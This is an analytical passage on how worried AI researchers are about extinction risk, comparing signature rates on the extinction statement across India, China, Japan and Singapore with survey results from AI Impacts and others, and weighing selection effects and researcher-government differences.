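India and China have similar rates of signatures per author, both well below the world average. India's low rate is probably not just chance, since even the top of its Poisson interval combined with the lowest estimate of its author count gives 3.6 signatures per thousand authors. Japan's rate could be close to the average or far below it, and Singapore's minimum is too low to be informative.

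These rates are crude. The pool includes students and scientists from other fields who co-wrote one AI paper, while the 690 signatories include philosophers and lawyers. Authors in India may also have been more likely than average to respond, which would mean that India has fewer authors than estimated and a higher signature rate. Conference authors would be a better basis for *N* because they are a narrower group and their papers list where they work.

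### Who hears of a text, and who feels free to sign it

Personal networks influence who takes part in almost every venue. Three of the eight Japanese signatories belong to the same small non-profit, and the organisers of the international dialogues invite mostly people they know. A poll of the audience at a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University suggests how large such selection effects can be. Their median answer to a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience weren't a sample of AI researchers, they answered more than two years later, and the wording differed slightly. But the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

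Interviewers who recruit through their own contacts have the same problem. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* noted that Palisade itself calls the group unrepresentative, because those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say and many came from safety teams.

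A high response rate doesn't correct for an invitation list that favours people in certain professional circles. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, drew its list partly from professional referrals and let participants nominate colleagues, so people outside these circles had less chance of an invitation. Of the 826 people who could be tracked, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, a higher rate than in most large surveys of AI researchers.

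Language is a weaker explanation for low signature rates than it seems. The extinction statement circulated mainly in English, and a year later Koichi Takahashi's group was still preparing what he called the first Japanese course on alignment, so some researchers in Japan and South Korea may have missed the debate. But academics in India and Singapore do most of their work in English, and India's signature rate is also low.

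The evidence on whether employers discourage researchers from signing is mostly indirect. The big Japanese, Korean and Indian companies are missing from the extinction statement, and Hiroshi Yamakawa's manifesto may have had private supporters at AI companies who didn't sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page says that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult. None of this shows that a Korean or Indian company stopped anyone from signing.

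The open letters' American origin probably matters more. It would explain why the Indian diaspora seems to have signed the extinction statement in much larger numbers than researchers in India. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay, but moving to California seems more likely to get someone sent a link to the statement than to make them so much more worried about extinction.

### What researchers answer when somebody asks them

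AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the team tried to write to everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents.

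About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 invitation and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. In December 2024 the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10 per cent), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. They published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

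*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions of the question at random. One was general, one asked about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and one covered only the next hundred years. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. The share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more was 47 per cent for the general question, 51 per cent for loss of control and 41 per cent for the next hundred years.

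By December 2024 the median for the general question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers.

Such answers predate ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gave a median chance of 5 per cent that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The median was the same in 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a separate team's 2019 survey of authors from two conferences, reported a median of 2 per cent, as Grace and colleagues noted.

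The AI Impacts numbers are guesses about something that has never happened, and researchers who know how to train a model aren't necessarily good at forecasting. When another team asked about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38 per cent and AI experts gave 3 per cent. The AI Impacts numbers are therefore better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how great it is.

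### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Opinions affect who answers a survey, as they affect who signs a letter. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. If many sceptics did the same, the published medians are too high. There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

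In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the charge that worried people inflated the 2023 results. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the final page, so few left when extinction came up. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best argument is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn people about extinction risk.

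That is more reassuring about campaigners than about sceptics. Dietterich could have read the questions and left without answering any. Grace estimates that about 15 per cent of those who looked at questions did this, though most of them probably left before any mention of extinction. Her tests also concern 2023, and the response rate was lower in 2024, so they may not fully apply to the newer median of 10 per cent.

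O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability because they think it hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In June and July 2024 they instead asked an open question about the one thing that most worried people about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named by around 10 per cent. They also found 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

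Their sample of 4,260 responses was larger than AI Impacts', but the response rate was lower. They report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only about 4 per cent of the people they invited ended up in the analysis, and Grace uses that figure when she compares the two surveys.

The results are less contradictory than they look, because someone may think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Similarly, 83 per cent of AI Impacts respondents in 2024 thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while under half said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Extinction can seem like a common worry or a rare one, depending on whether respondents are asked to estimate its likelihood or rank it against other dangers.

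### Researchers who studied in Asia

In 2023 AI Impacts looked up details about many of the people who hadn't responded to its survey, to see which groups were missing. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average. Those who responded expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. If they had been represented in proportion to their numbers, respondents as a whole would therefore have appeared slightly more worried.

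This is the best available evidence on whether *p* or *q* explains the low signature rates in India and China. Researchers who studied in Asia gave higher estimates than others did. Their estimates should have been lower if researchers in Asia signed less because they were less worried. They also answered almost as often as others when an organisation in Berkeley wrote to them personally, whereas the signature rates in India and China are under a third of the world average. Both results suggest that *q* was low, meaning that worried researchers in those countries mostly didn't hear of the statement or didn't feel moved to sign it.

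The comparison has a serious weakness, because it groups people by where they studied, not where they work. An engineer who studied in Delhi and now works in Seattle counts as Asian, and graduates of Chinese universities may dominate the group. Researchers who stayed in Tokyo or Seoul could think quite differently.

A national breakdown would be more useful. Between 60 and 150 people in India answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, enough for a rough estimate with a margin of error of about 8 to 13 percentage points on a question that splits opinion evenly. That could show whether most Indian researchers think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 3 per cent from 6 per cent on existential risk.

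The surveys also show that many concerned researchers around the world are not on the extinction statement's list of signatories. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey five months after the statement came out. If 47 per cent of the 20,000 authors it contacted put the risk at 10 per cent or more, that is over 9,000 people. The list displays about 690 names, so it includes at most about 7 per cent of them. Even if every author who didn't respond thought the danger negligible, there would still be about 1,300 concerned researchers, nearly twice the number of names on the list. Some of these people may not regard extinction as a global priority, and others may have signed without being displayed. But for a typical AI researcher in any country, a missing signature is almost no evidence of disagreement.

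All these answers predate the security breaches of July 2026. A Cybernews poll from October 2026 covered only 103 researchers, too few to show whether the breaches changed opinion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost four in ten of them wanted slower development of the most advanced systems and that 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

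### Are researchers more worried than their governments?

Researchers may be more worried than their governments, or the two may largely agree, and the record may not be enough to determine which is true. One test is to count how many participants hold government posts. If most do, their participation is not evidence that researchers disagree with officials.

In the table, a government post means a post in a ministry, a regulator or a national AI safety institute. It doesn't include professorships at state universities or staff posts in public research programmes.

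| Venue | People from the four countries | With government posts | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | 18 | 0 (0%) | Themselves |
| Early pause list | 12 | 0 (0%) | Themselves |
| First four International Dialogues | 2 | 2 (100%) | Organisers |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 25 | 12 (48%) | Organisers, including Singapore's government |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | 33 | 12 (36%) | Organisers, including Singapore's government |
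| *International AI Safety Report* | 5 | 1 (20%) | Governments, except for Alice Oh |
| United Nations panel | 4 | 0 (0%) | The UN |

At first sight, the table suggests that researchers are more worried than officials. The open letters contain the most alarming demands, and no official from the four countries signed either. Singapore looks like a clear example. Harold Soh signed the extinction statement, and Chern Han Yong and Nathaël Da Costa signed the pause letter. All three are from universities. Kwok-Yan Lam, Ong Chen Hui and Denise Wong, who took part in the dialogues or the report, all have government posts.

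But officials often avoid open letters whatever they think, and governments naturally nominate people they trust. This would produce the same division even if everyone in Singapore held identical views. The Beijing statement that Lam signed, shortly before he became head of the national AI safety institute, is also at least as strong as the sentence Soh signed, so the officials did not always sign milder texts.

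Job titles also understate how involved governments are. Governments picked four of the five people who worked on the report, though only one is an official. The table lists Balaraman Ravindran as an academic, but he chaired the committee that drafted India's AI guidelines. Outside Singapore, eight of the nine places on the two editions of the Singapore Consensus went to a ministry or an AI safety institute. For Japan and South Korea, comparing that text with government policy therefore doesn't compare two independent views.

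People like Lam and Ravindran are poor evidence that researchers and governments agree, because they belong to both groups. The surveys are better evidence. Asked an open question about AI, researchers mention misuse, false information and jobs, much as Japan's cabinet did in its first national plan. Asked directly about extinction, about half of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Similarly, the four governments wrote about growth, crime and privacy in their own documents, but signed warnings about catastrophic harm and AI that evades oversight when other countries presented them with the text. Some of the apparent gap between researchers and governments may therefore come from comparing researchers' answers to a direct question about extinction with what governments write when nobody has asked about it.

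Government funding is a better reason to suspect a real difference. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68 per cent of researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. AI Impacts, which asked about society's priorities, got 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. India's allocation of about 0.2 per cent of its AI programme to safe and trusted AI is hard to reconcile with these results. However, researchers have an interest in more money for research. The surveys were also global, so Indian researchers might be happier with their government's budget than the average respondent would be.

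Worry about AI doesn't always mean support for slowing it down either. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development would make researchers most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. South Korea's science minister would have found about as much support as opposition among them for pressing ahead.
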